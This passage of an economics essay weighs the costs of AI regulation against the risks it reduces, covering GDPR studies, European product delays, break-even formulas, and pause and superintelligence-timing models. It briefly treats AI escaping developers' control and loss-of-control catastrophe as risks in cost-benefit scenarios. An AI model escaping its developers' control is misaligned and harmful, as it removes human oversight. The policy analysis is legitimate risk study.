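Complying with different laws in several states could multiply the cost. Furman thinks the dozens of state AI laws could over time become a bigger obstacle than delays in building data centers, and wants the federal government to override them. This argument is weaker for laws on advanced models, because their requirements overlap. A developer that reports every incident within 72 hours, as New York requires, also meets the usual 15-day deadline in California and Illinois, and one safety framework can probably serve all three states with small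 changes. The argument is stronger for laws on how businesses use AI, which differ more and apply to far more companies.

Levine's paper for the Cato Institute cites forecasts by Goldman Sachs and others that AI could raise the world's output by 2 to 10 percent. These forecasts cover everything AI might add, so estimating the forgone benefit also requires assuming what share of it a law would remove. Suppose AI adds 5 percent to the output of a $30 trillion economy, or $1.5 trillion a year. A law that removes 1 percent of this costs $15 billion a year, and one that removes 10 percent costs $150 billion. The choice of share affects the estimate far more than refining the growth forecast would, and the growth forecast provides no information about which share is right.

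### Apps and start-ups after the EU's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, limits how companies may collect and use personal data, gives people rights over their data, and allows large fines for violations. Economists have studied it closely, and their results are the closest we have to measurements of how a broad rule affects software companies.

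In the 2022 working paper *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new apps fell by half in the quarters after the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, took effect. Using a structural model, they estimated that in the long run the law reduced both the use of apps and their value to consumers by about a third. These estimates don't include the benefits of better privacy.

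The fall in new apps is much too steep to come from lost sales alone. Frey and Presidente estimated in *Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* that the GDPR reduced exposed companies' sales by about 2 percent and their profits by about 8 percent. Even with an elasticity of 1.5, a 2 percent loss of revenue would mean only 3 percent fewer new products. But the companies they studied were much larger than the typical app developer, and a fixed compliance cost can explain the difference. If an app costs $2,000 to make and compliance adds $1,000, the effect is the same as losing a third of revenue. With an elasticity of 1.5, the number of new apps would then fall by half, as observed.

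It is harder to say how much of the fall the GDPR caused, because apps available to Europeans were usually available everywhere else too, which left no good comparison group of unaffected apps. Google also tightened its store's technical requirements in the second half of 2018, which would have discouraged some developers of cheap apps even without the GDPR.

The apps that left often had few users, so consumers would lose little without them. The missing new apps matter more if developers can't predict which ones will succeed, because some of the missing ones would then have become popular. The loss would be smaller if companies dropped only their least valuable projects. The estimated loss of a third depends heavily on how unpredictable success is.

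SB 53 and the RAISE Act probably won't have a similar effect, because their full duties begin at $500 million in revenue and so don't apply to small app developers. The EU's high-risk rules are a closer match because they will apply to small companies from December 2027, though some requirements are lighter for them.

*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. In the paper's 2018 version, the number of EU deals fell by 17.6 percent and the average amount per deal by 39.6 percent, relative to American deals.

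If both falls applied to the same deals, the money going to European start-ups would have halved, which is a lot to attribute to a privacy law in its first few months. Like the studies of drug classes, the comparison also counts shifts as losses, such as a deal that an investor moves from Berlin to Boston. American venture capital was also having an exceptionally good year, and any cause of that boom that didn't reach Europe would look like an effect of the GDPR. Some fall in investment is plausible, since investors had reason to wait and see how regulators would apply the law, but the estimated size is doubtful and the fall may not last.

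Furman cites this study by Jia, Jin and Wagman as evidence that the EU's more extensive "AI rules have slowed progress there." But Jia, Jin and Wagman measured the effect of a privacy law on technology start-ups of all kinds in 2018. The Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. The study can support the claim that a broad rule on data may deter investors, but it can't show what a rule on AI models does.

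### Which laws delayed AI products in Europe

Europeans have waited longer than Americans for several AI products, and critics of the AI Act often cite these delays. The best-known ones all happened before the Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025.

| Product | What happened | Law involved |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy | OpenAI withdrew it for about four weeks in spring 2023 after an order from the privacy regulator | GDPR |
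| Google's Bard | It reached the EU in July 2023, about four months after the first American users got it | GDPR |
| Meta AI | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence | It reached European iPhones in spring 2025, about five months after American ones | Digital Markets Act |

The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, requires the largest platforms to open their products to rivals. Apple said that complying would weaken its users' privacy and security, but it was also in a dispute with the European Commission over the law, so it had a reason to blame the law for delaying its AI features in the EU. Those features also reached users of other languages late, which suggests that ordinary development work explains part of the delay.

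The privacy law is the more convincing cause of the delays to Bard and Meta AI, because the Irish privacy regulator had raised objections before each launch. In all four cases, users got the product within a year. These products already existed, so the harm came from the wait, as with slower drug reviews, and the usual elasticity does not apply.

An American order later caused a larger interruption. On June 12, 2026, the US government issued an export control directive that barred non-US citizens from using Anthropic's models Mythos and Fable, according to CSIS. The government was worried about security after reports that Mythos could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. These models were missing from Europe that summer because of the American order, not the AI Act.

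Anthropic had already restricted the release of Mythos in April, before the directive. Developers sometimes hold back a model because they consider it dangerous, lack computing power, or haven't finished the product. A late launch is evidence against a law only if the company would have launched earlier without it.

### Why the first year of state rules is hard to read

By December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, and the developers it covers had released new models during that time. If the law had halved the number of releases, as happened with apps, the drop would probably be visible by now, but smaller effects would not be.

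Suppose five developers each released four major models in the year before the law. If the number of releases varies as much as counts of chance events usually do, the total would have to fall from 20 to 9 for the drop to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. The rough calculation of SB 53's costs predicts a fall of less than one model.

Research spending can't settle the question either, because competition to build larger models, the supply of chips, the price of electricity and investor sentiment all affect it. If spending rose 50 percent in the year after a law took effect, the law might have had no effect, or spending might have risen 52 percent without it.

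Studies of the 2022 drug law could compare companies that depended more on Medicare with others that depended less. Advanced AI has no similar comparison group. Nearly every leading American developer has customers in California, so SB 53 covers them. Developers below the law's thresholds are a poor comparison because they are smaller, raise money in other ways and often build on the large companies' models. Chinese developers are also a poor comparison because American rules limit the chips they can buy. Comparing California with Texas doesn't help either, because a safety report published for one state is available in every state.

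The starting date for measuring SB 53's effect is also unclear. Twenty companies had promised to publish safety frameworks at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, long before SB 53. Companies that kept the promise already bore much of the cost in 2025, so a comparison of 2025 with 2026 would find almost no change. Since then they have also had to deal with the EU's duties, the federal campaign against state laws, and voluntary government tests before release, which five developers have now agreed to with the Commerce Department's AI safety center. These overlapping changes make the effect of SB 53 hard to isolate.

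Stock prices react faster than research but are no easier to interpret. Technology companies lost about $2.5 trillion in market value in the days after the November 2026 midterm elections, and Smith connects the fall to the new Congress. Investors may have expected stricter AI rules, but they may also have expected Congress to make data centers harder to build, or the shares may simply have been overpriced. Even a fall caused entirely by regulation would measure lost profits, some of which might go to customers or rivals.

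States have also rejected the rules that would be most informative to study. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. CSIS found that no newer state bill it examined kept that requirement, and that lawmakers removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Finding that the enacted laws did no harm would be weak evidence about the stricter bills that failed, just as a small effect from the 2022 drug law is weak evidence about H.R. 3.

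The EU's postponement may have accidentally created a better test. From December 2027 to August 2028, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems, such as hiring software, but not yet to AI inside products such as medical devices. Researchers could compare the number of new systems in each group before and after December 2027, though companies in both will be preparing in advance. A smaller test will be possible in 2028, when audits begin in Illinois but remain optional in California, though any developer that sells in both states will pay for the audit wherever its engineers work.

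## Weighing delayed AI benefits against reduced risk

Weighing an AI rule's forgone benefits against the harm it prevents requires first knowing which benefits the rule affects. Most rules affect only part of what AI might achieve, though critics often cite the value of all of it.

### Benefits now, soon and later

The best-measured benefit of AI already in use comes from breast screening in Sweden. Two radiologists normally read each woman's mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues compared this method with AI-supported reading (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*, 2026), randomly assigning 105,934 women to one or the other (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026). Screening with AI caught 80.5 percent of cancers, compared with 73.8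 percent without it, and gave no more false alarms (Diagnostic Imaging, 2026).

Doctors also found fewer cancers between screenings in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76. That is about 82 women compared with 93, so the difference could be due to chance. If it is real, a country that screens a million women a year and adopts the software a year late will have about 210 more women whose cancers are found between screenings. These are the victims of delay that critics have in mind, and here we can at least estimate their number.

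Laws such as California's SB 53, which cover powerful general-purpose models, don't affect this software because it does only one job. The EU's rules for AI in medical devices will probably affect it from August 2028. But the trial is also the kind of testing a safety rule might require, and without it nobody would know that the software works.

Most of Furman's examples, such as self-driving cars and personal tutors, fall into a second group, products that companies hope to build with today's AI models or the next few. The largest claims are about much stronger systems. Amodei expects cures for most major diseases within a decade, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes therapies that would restore old people to youthful health.

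Forecasts of economic growth mix all three groups. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, cite a McKinsey forecast that AI and other automation will add 0.6 to 3.6 percentage points a year to US growth between 2023 and 2040. After 17 years, the economy would be about 10 percent larger than it would otherwise have been at the low end, and 80 percent larger at the high end. Early output figures can't narrow this range much, because companies may have to spend years reorganizing before a new technology makes them more productive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) summarizes research on this pattern, which economists call the productivity J-curve.

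| Benefits | Reporting duties for large developers | EU rules for high-risk uses | Pause on training stronger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| From AI already in use | Hardly affected | Some affected | Not affected |
| Expected soon | Slightly affected | Some affected | Late if they need a newer model |
| Hoped for from much stronger systems | Slightly affected | Affected once companies sell them for such uses | Late |

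Critics who weigh the value of a cure for cancer against SB 53's paperwork are comparing AI's largest benefit with a rule that barely affects it.

### Why a late model need not mean an equally late cure

AI already saves scientists time. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 British and American researchers. They said AI saves them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spend on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). Seven hours may be too high, because respondents estimated their own savings and Google sells AI. The growing backlog is more believable, since it makes AI look less useful.

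OpenAI's evidence has a similar limit. In Liao, Shan and Chatterji's *Science at the Frontier* (2026), 98 percent of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery* (2026) points out that the survey asked 250 people to imagine a discovery ten years away, so it measures their expectations rather than what AI has done. More than half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT concerned reading and writing. Experiments remain slow and expensive, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, and Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls checking AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

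When testing is slow, delaying an AI model by a year can delay a new drug by less than a year. Suppose a drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and review, and a stronger model would double the speed of the laboratory work only. If the model arrives today, the drug is ready in ten years. If a rule delays the model by a year, scientists do a quarter of the laboratory work at the old speed during that year and finish the rest in eighteen months. The drug is then ready in ten and a half years, so patients wait six months longer.

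If the model makes laboratory work $k$ times as fast, patients wait $1 - 1/k$ years longer for the drug for each year the model is delayed, or about eleven months when $k$ is ten. This wait is limited because scientists can finish the work without the model. If the work takes four years without the model and two with it, the drug is never more than two years late, however long the model is delayed. If trials already have a queue of candidates, the drug may not be late at all.

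A year's delay to the model delays a drug by a full year if scientists could never find the drug without the model. This may be true of the most ambitious cures, for which nobody has a promising approach. Delay also does more harm if stronger AI would shorten the trials, for example by picking candidates that fail less often.

### The break-even rule

Suppose AI products will bring benefits worth $B$ a year, and that they also bring a chance of a harm of size $H$. A safety rule makes the products $d$ years late and lowers the chance of the harm by $\Delta p$. The delay costs society $d \times B$. The rule prevents an expected harm of $\Delta p \times H$, so it is worth having if

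$$\Delta p \times H > d \times B$$

The break-even risk reduction is the smallest cut in the chance of harm that justifies the rule, and it equals $d \times B / H$. If the rule also prevents some products altogether or costs money to follow, the numerator also includes those losses.

The formula doesn't include the original chance of the harm. Two people can disagree about whether AI has a 5 or a 50 percent chance of causing a disaster and still agree about a rule, if they think it would lower that chance by the same number of percentage points. The original chance matters only because a rule can't remove more risk than there is.

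A disaster that permanently ends AI's benefits makes $H$ very large even if it does no other damage. At a discount rate of 3 percent, a benefit of $B$ a year forever is worth about 33 times $B$ today, so a one-year delay breaks even by cutting the chance of the disaster by 3 percentage points. This is the best argument for caution, because a delay loses only a small part of the value that the disaster would destroy. The argument is weaker for people who would die before the delayed benefit arrives, because they lose all of it.

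### A small compliance cost

The numbers in this example are invented, except for the elasticity range of 0.25 to 1.5, which comes from drug research. Five AI developers each have $5 billion a year for research and $15 million in compliance costs, like the largest company in the SB 53 example. The compliance costs are equivalent to losing 0.3 percent of revenue, so the developers produce 0.075 to 0.45 percent fewer new products. If their new products are worth $300 billion a year to society, society loses $225 million to $1.35 billion a year in benefits. With the $75 million the developers spend on compliance, the total cost is between $0.3 billion and $1.4 billion a year.

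| Size of the harm | Break-even cut in the yearly chance, elasticity 0.25 | Break-even cut in the yearly chance, elasticity 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 30 percentage points | More than one incident a year |
| $100 billion | 0.3 points | 1.4 points |
| $1 trillion | 0.03 points | 0.14 points |

The smallest harm in the table, $1 billion, is about where California's definition of a catastrophe starts. If incidents of that size were the only danger, the law would have to prevent one every three years at the low elasticity, which is a lot to expect from a published report. If the danger is a pandemic costing trillions, preventing one in several centuries would be enough. The required rate of prevention changes about fivefold across the elasticity range and a thousandfold across the range of harms. Using the average value of a product also overstates the loss if companies drop their least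 valuable projects first.

A reporting law does not reduce risk if developers already do everything it requires, though in that case most of the compliance cost disappears too. At worst, the paperwork would take safety staff away from safety work, which would add cost and raise the risk.

### A two-year pause

A pause on training stronger models delays products directly, whatever companies expect to earn, so the main calculation doesn't need the elasticity. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that stronger models would bring benefits worth $1 trillion a year, a pause delays them by two years, and the harm would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output. Existing AI stays in use, so its benefits don't count as a loss. Each row after the first changes one assumption.

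| Assumption changed | Loss from the pause | Break-even cut in the chance of harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2 trillion | 2 points |
| Benefits are worth $5 trillion a year | $10 trillion | 10 points |
| Products arrive one year late instead of two | $1 trillion | 1 point |
| A tenth of the products are also missing for 30 years | $5 trillion | 5 points |
| The harm costs $10 trillion | $2 trillion | 20 points |
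| The harm costs $1,000 trillion | $2 trillion | 0.2 points |

Elasticity could matter again in the fourth row if investors who fear another pause put their money elsewhere. Society loses more benefit from missing a tenth of the products for 30 years than from getting all of them two years late.

Money is a strained measure when the harm is human extinction. Valuing 40 remaining years for each of 8.2 billion people at $100,000 a year gives about $33,000 trillion, so the pause would break even if it cut the risk by 1 in 16,000. But the $1 trillion of benefits leaves out the lives that AI might save. Bostrom notes that 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If much stronger AI would prevent all of those deaths, 0.76 percent of the world's population would die for each year of delay, and a two-year pause would have to cut the risk of extinction by about 1.5 percentage points, far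 more than 1 in 16,000.

### Growth against extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) models a society that can use AI to grow by 10 percent a year but runs a 1 percent risk of extinction in each year it does so. Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 percent risk is therefore equivalent to losing 6 percent of consumption, less than the 10 percent that growth adds, so in this model society should go ahead. As people get richer, they value their lives more highly relative to their consumption, and society should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption. At a 2 percent risk, the equivalent loss is 12 percent from the start, so society should never begin.

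In Jones's model, how long society should use AI before stopping depends on gamma, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. When gamma is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, and society should use AI for 40 years, becoming 55 times as rich and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. When gamma is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit, and society should stop after four and a half years, 57 percent richer, having run a total extinction risk of 4 percent. Jones calls the yearly risks he assumes "completely made up".

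In his second calculation, society decides once whether to use AI, and the whole risk of extinction comes at that moment. The table gives the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, the economy would grow by 2 percent a year.

| Gamma | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Unlimited wealth | Unlimited wealth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
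| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

If gamma is 2 or more, which Jones finds more plausible, even unlimited wealth justifies only a few percent risk of extinction. Longer lives justify far more risk, because they don't lose value the way extra money does. When the danger is extinction, critics of AI rules therefore have a stronger argument if they cite cures rather than forecasts of output, and cures also depend most on slow testing.

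Jones compares using AI now with never using it, so his table doesn't show whether to wait. He notes that it may be best to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk. Tom Houlden added a pause to the calculation in *An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* (2024), a commentary for the effective altruism movement. In August 2025 he corrected an error in his code and found that some pauses were worthwhile after all. Jones later estimated that it would be worth spending at least 1 percent of national output a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI, according to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025). For the United States that is about $300 billion a year, thousands of times the compliance cost in the first example.

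### Adopting AI slowly while learning

Acemoglu and Lensman ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that may turn out to be harmful. In their example, there is a 20 percent chance that AI has disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster comes after 20 years on average, causes yearly damage worth one to five times the output of each industry using AI, and leaves half of those industries unable to switch back. The chance that a disaster is still to come falls with each year that passes without one, from 20 percent at the start to about 8 percent after 20 years and about 3 percent after 40.

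The best plan is to start with the industries where a disaster would do least damage and bring in the others as confidence grows. If AI raises yearly growth from 2 to 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If it raises growth to 3.8 percent, adoption should take almost 60, because more capable AI is assumed to do more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so a short delay at the beginning loses little.

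The 40- and 60-year figures depend on how bad the disaster is. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that in every industry the damage would be at least as large as everything AI produces there. According to the abstract of the published version of *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, faster growth calls for slower adoption only if the damage is large. People in their model don't mind risk, and aversion to it would usually argue for more caution. But the model also assumes that society learns as much about AI by waiting as by using it. This makes waiting look better than it is, because companies and regulators learn about many faults only when people use a product.

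In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow for both kinds of learning. They consider a company that gains more than society does if a technology succeeds, or suffers less if it fails, and may know things the regulator doesn't. They prove that the policy with the best worst-case result is a limit on how far the company can scale the technology in each period, which the regulator adjusts as evidence arrives. The proof supports rules that change with evidence over a fixed ban or no limit, but it doesn't establish how fast is too fast, which depends on the chance of harm and the size of the benefits.

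The argument for delay is strongest when the damage can't be undone. If a company can withdraw a faulty product and compensate its users, society loses little by trying it early. But nobody can withdraw an AI system that has escaped its developers' control or a published recipe for a biological weapon.

### How long to wait for superintelligence

Bostrom favors the least delay, although he worries about extinction too. He counts only the interests of people alive today, and assumes that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, would either kill everyone or cut death rates to those of a healthy 20-year-old. In the second case, average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 1,400. Compared with never launching, launching now gives a longer expected life as long as the risk of extinction is below 97 percent, since 3 percent of 1,400 is about 40. If AI added only 20 years of life,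 the limit would be 33 percent.

Few people propose never building it, so Bostrom's calculation of how long to wait is more useful. Let $m_0$ be the yearly death rate now, 1 in 40, and $m_1$ the rate after a successful launch, 1 in 1,400. If safety research lowers the risk of a failed launch at a steady rate $r$, the best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

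Above this level, another year of safety research saves more expected life than people lose by waiting. The table gives the waiting times from his formula. The last column replaces the death rate of 1 in 40 with 0.76 percent, the share of the world's population that dies each year.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk at first 50% | Risk at first 20% | Risk at first 20%, with today's death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
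| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 8 months | 11 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 4.4 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.8 years |

Waiting is pointless if safety research achieves almost nothing, and it can be short if research succeeds quickly. Long waits make sense in between.

The last column shows a weakness in how Bostrom estimates impatience. He gets an annual death rate of 1 in 40 from average remaining life, but most people alive today are young and few of them will die soon. His rate would mean about 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the total implied by his own figure of 170,000 a day. With the real rate, one of his waits grows from eight months to 11 years. The true wait is somewhat shorter, because today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, but it is still many years.

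Bostrom's later calculations answer part of this objection. He assumes that safety research speeds up once developers have the finished system to study, and slows again after the easiest problems are solved. Under these assumptions, the best plan is usually to develop the system quickly and pause for months or a few years before releasing it. This remains roughly true even if death rates fall sharply before the release, as long as people discount the future at 3 percent a year. He also considers safety tests, and finds it better to base the launch date on the results than to fix it in advance.

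The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects to the whole approach and calls AI accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that its calculation assumes away nearly all the moral and practical problems, and that others would still quote it as a case for speed. Bostrom replied that he doesn't consider counting only existing people the whole truth, but thinks it deserves a place in a fuller view.

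Counting future people changes the result greatly, because a ten-year delay would harm them only a little, while extinction would prevent them from ever living. Bostrom argued in 2003 that very long delays can be worth it if they make extinction less likely. His newer paper is more useful as a reminder of who is harmed by waiting. A sick 80-year-old may reasonably prefer an early launch that a healthy 20-year-old would refuse. Governments already make choices like this when they decide how much to test a new drug while patients are dying.

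### Whether the extra time makes AI safer

All the cases for delay assume that people use the time well. Bostrom lists ways a pause could fail: developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programs, a temporary ban might become permanent, or chips and algorithms could keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. Any of these could leave the risk unchanged or higher, and then no value of $H$ justifies the delay.

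Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, calculates what a pause might achieve if it works. In this scenario, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of losing control of AI to about 1 percent and to delay no new capability by more than a year. The developer first puts its computing power into safety research, then follows its original development plan. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a year's delay cuts the share needed for this plan from half to an eighth, and the developer can use the rest for safety.

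If safety research is just productive enough for this plan to work, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent. The developer's customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services, including everything they would have received in the first two years, so the pause would take away benefits that people already have. The loss equals about eight months of average service. By the break-even rule, the plan is worthwhile if a catastrophe would do more harm than losing about one year of those services.

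The 75 percent figure comes from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and many researchers would put the risk far lower. If the risk is really 7.5 percent and falls by the same proportion, the delay is worthwhile only if the catastrophe would wipe out at least about ten years of services, which a loss of human control surely would. The bigger uncertainty in Gan's analysis is how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no plan can keep both promises.

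The risk also depends on who pauses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) compares a pause by the leading country alone with one that both it and its closest rival keep. If the leader pauses alone, it can do so for 12 months before the rival overtakes it, and the estimated chance of a global catastrophe is 29 percent. If both pause, the chance is 6.7 percent with a 24-month pause and 2.3 percent with a 36-month one. These estimates assume that the most dangerous stretch of AI development would take 18 months at full speed. If that stretch would take 36 months, the estimates rise to 49, 26 and 10 percent.

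The third year of the shared pause lowers the risk by 4.4 percentage points in the faster case and about 16 in the slower one. By the break-even rule, that year is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be worse than losing 23 years of the delayed benefits in the faster case, or about six years in the slower one. Extinction would be worse than either loss, but a disaster from which the world recovered within a decade would justify the third year only in the slower case.
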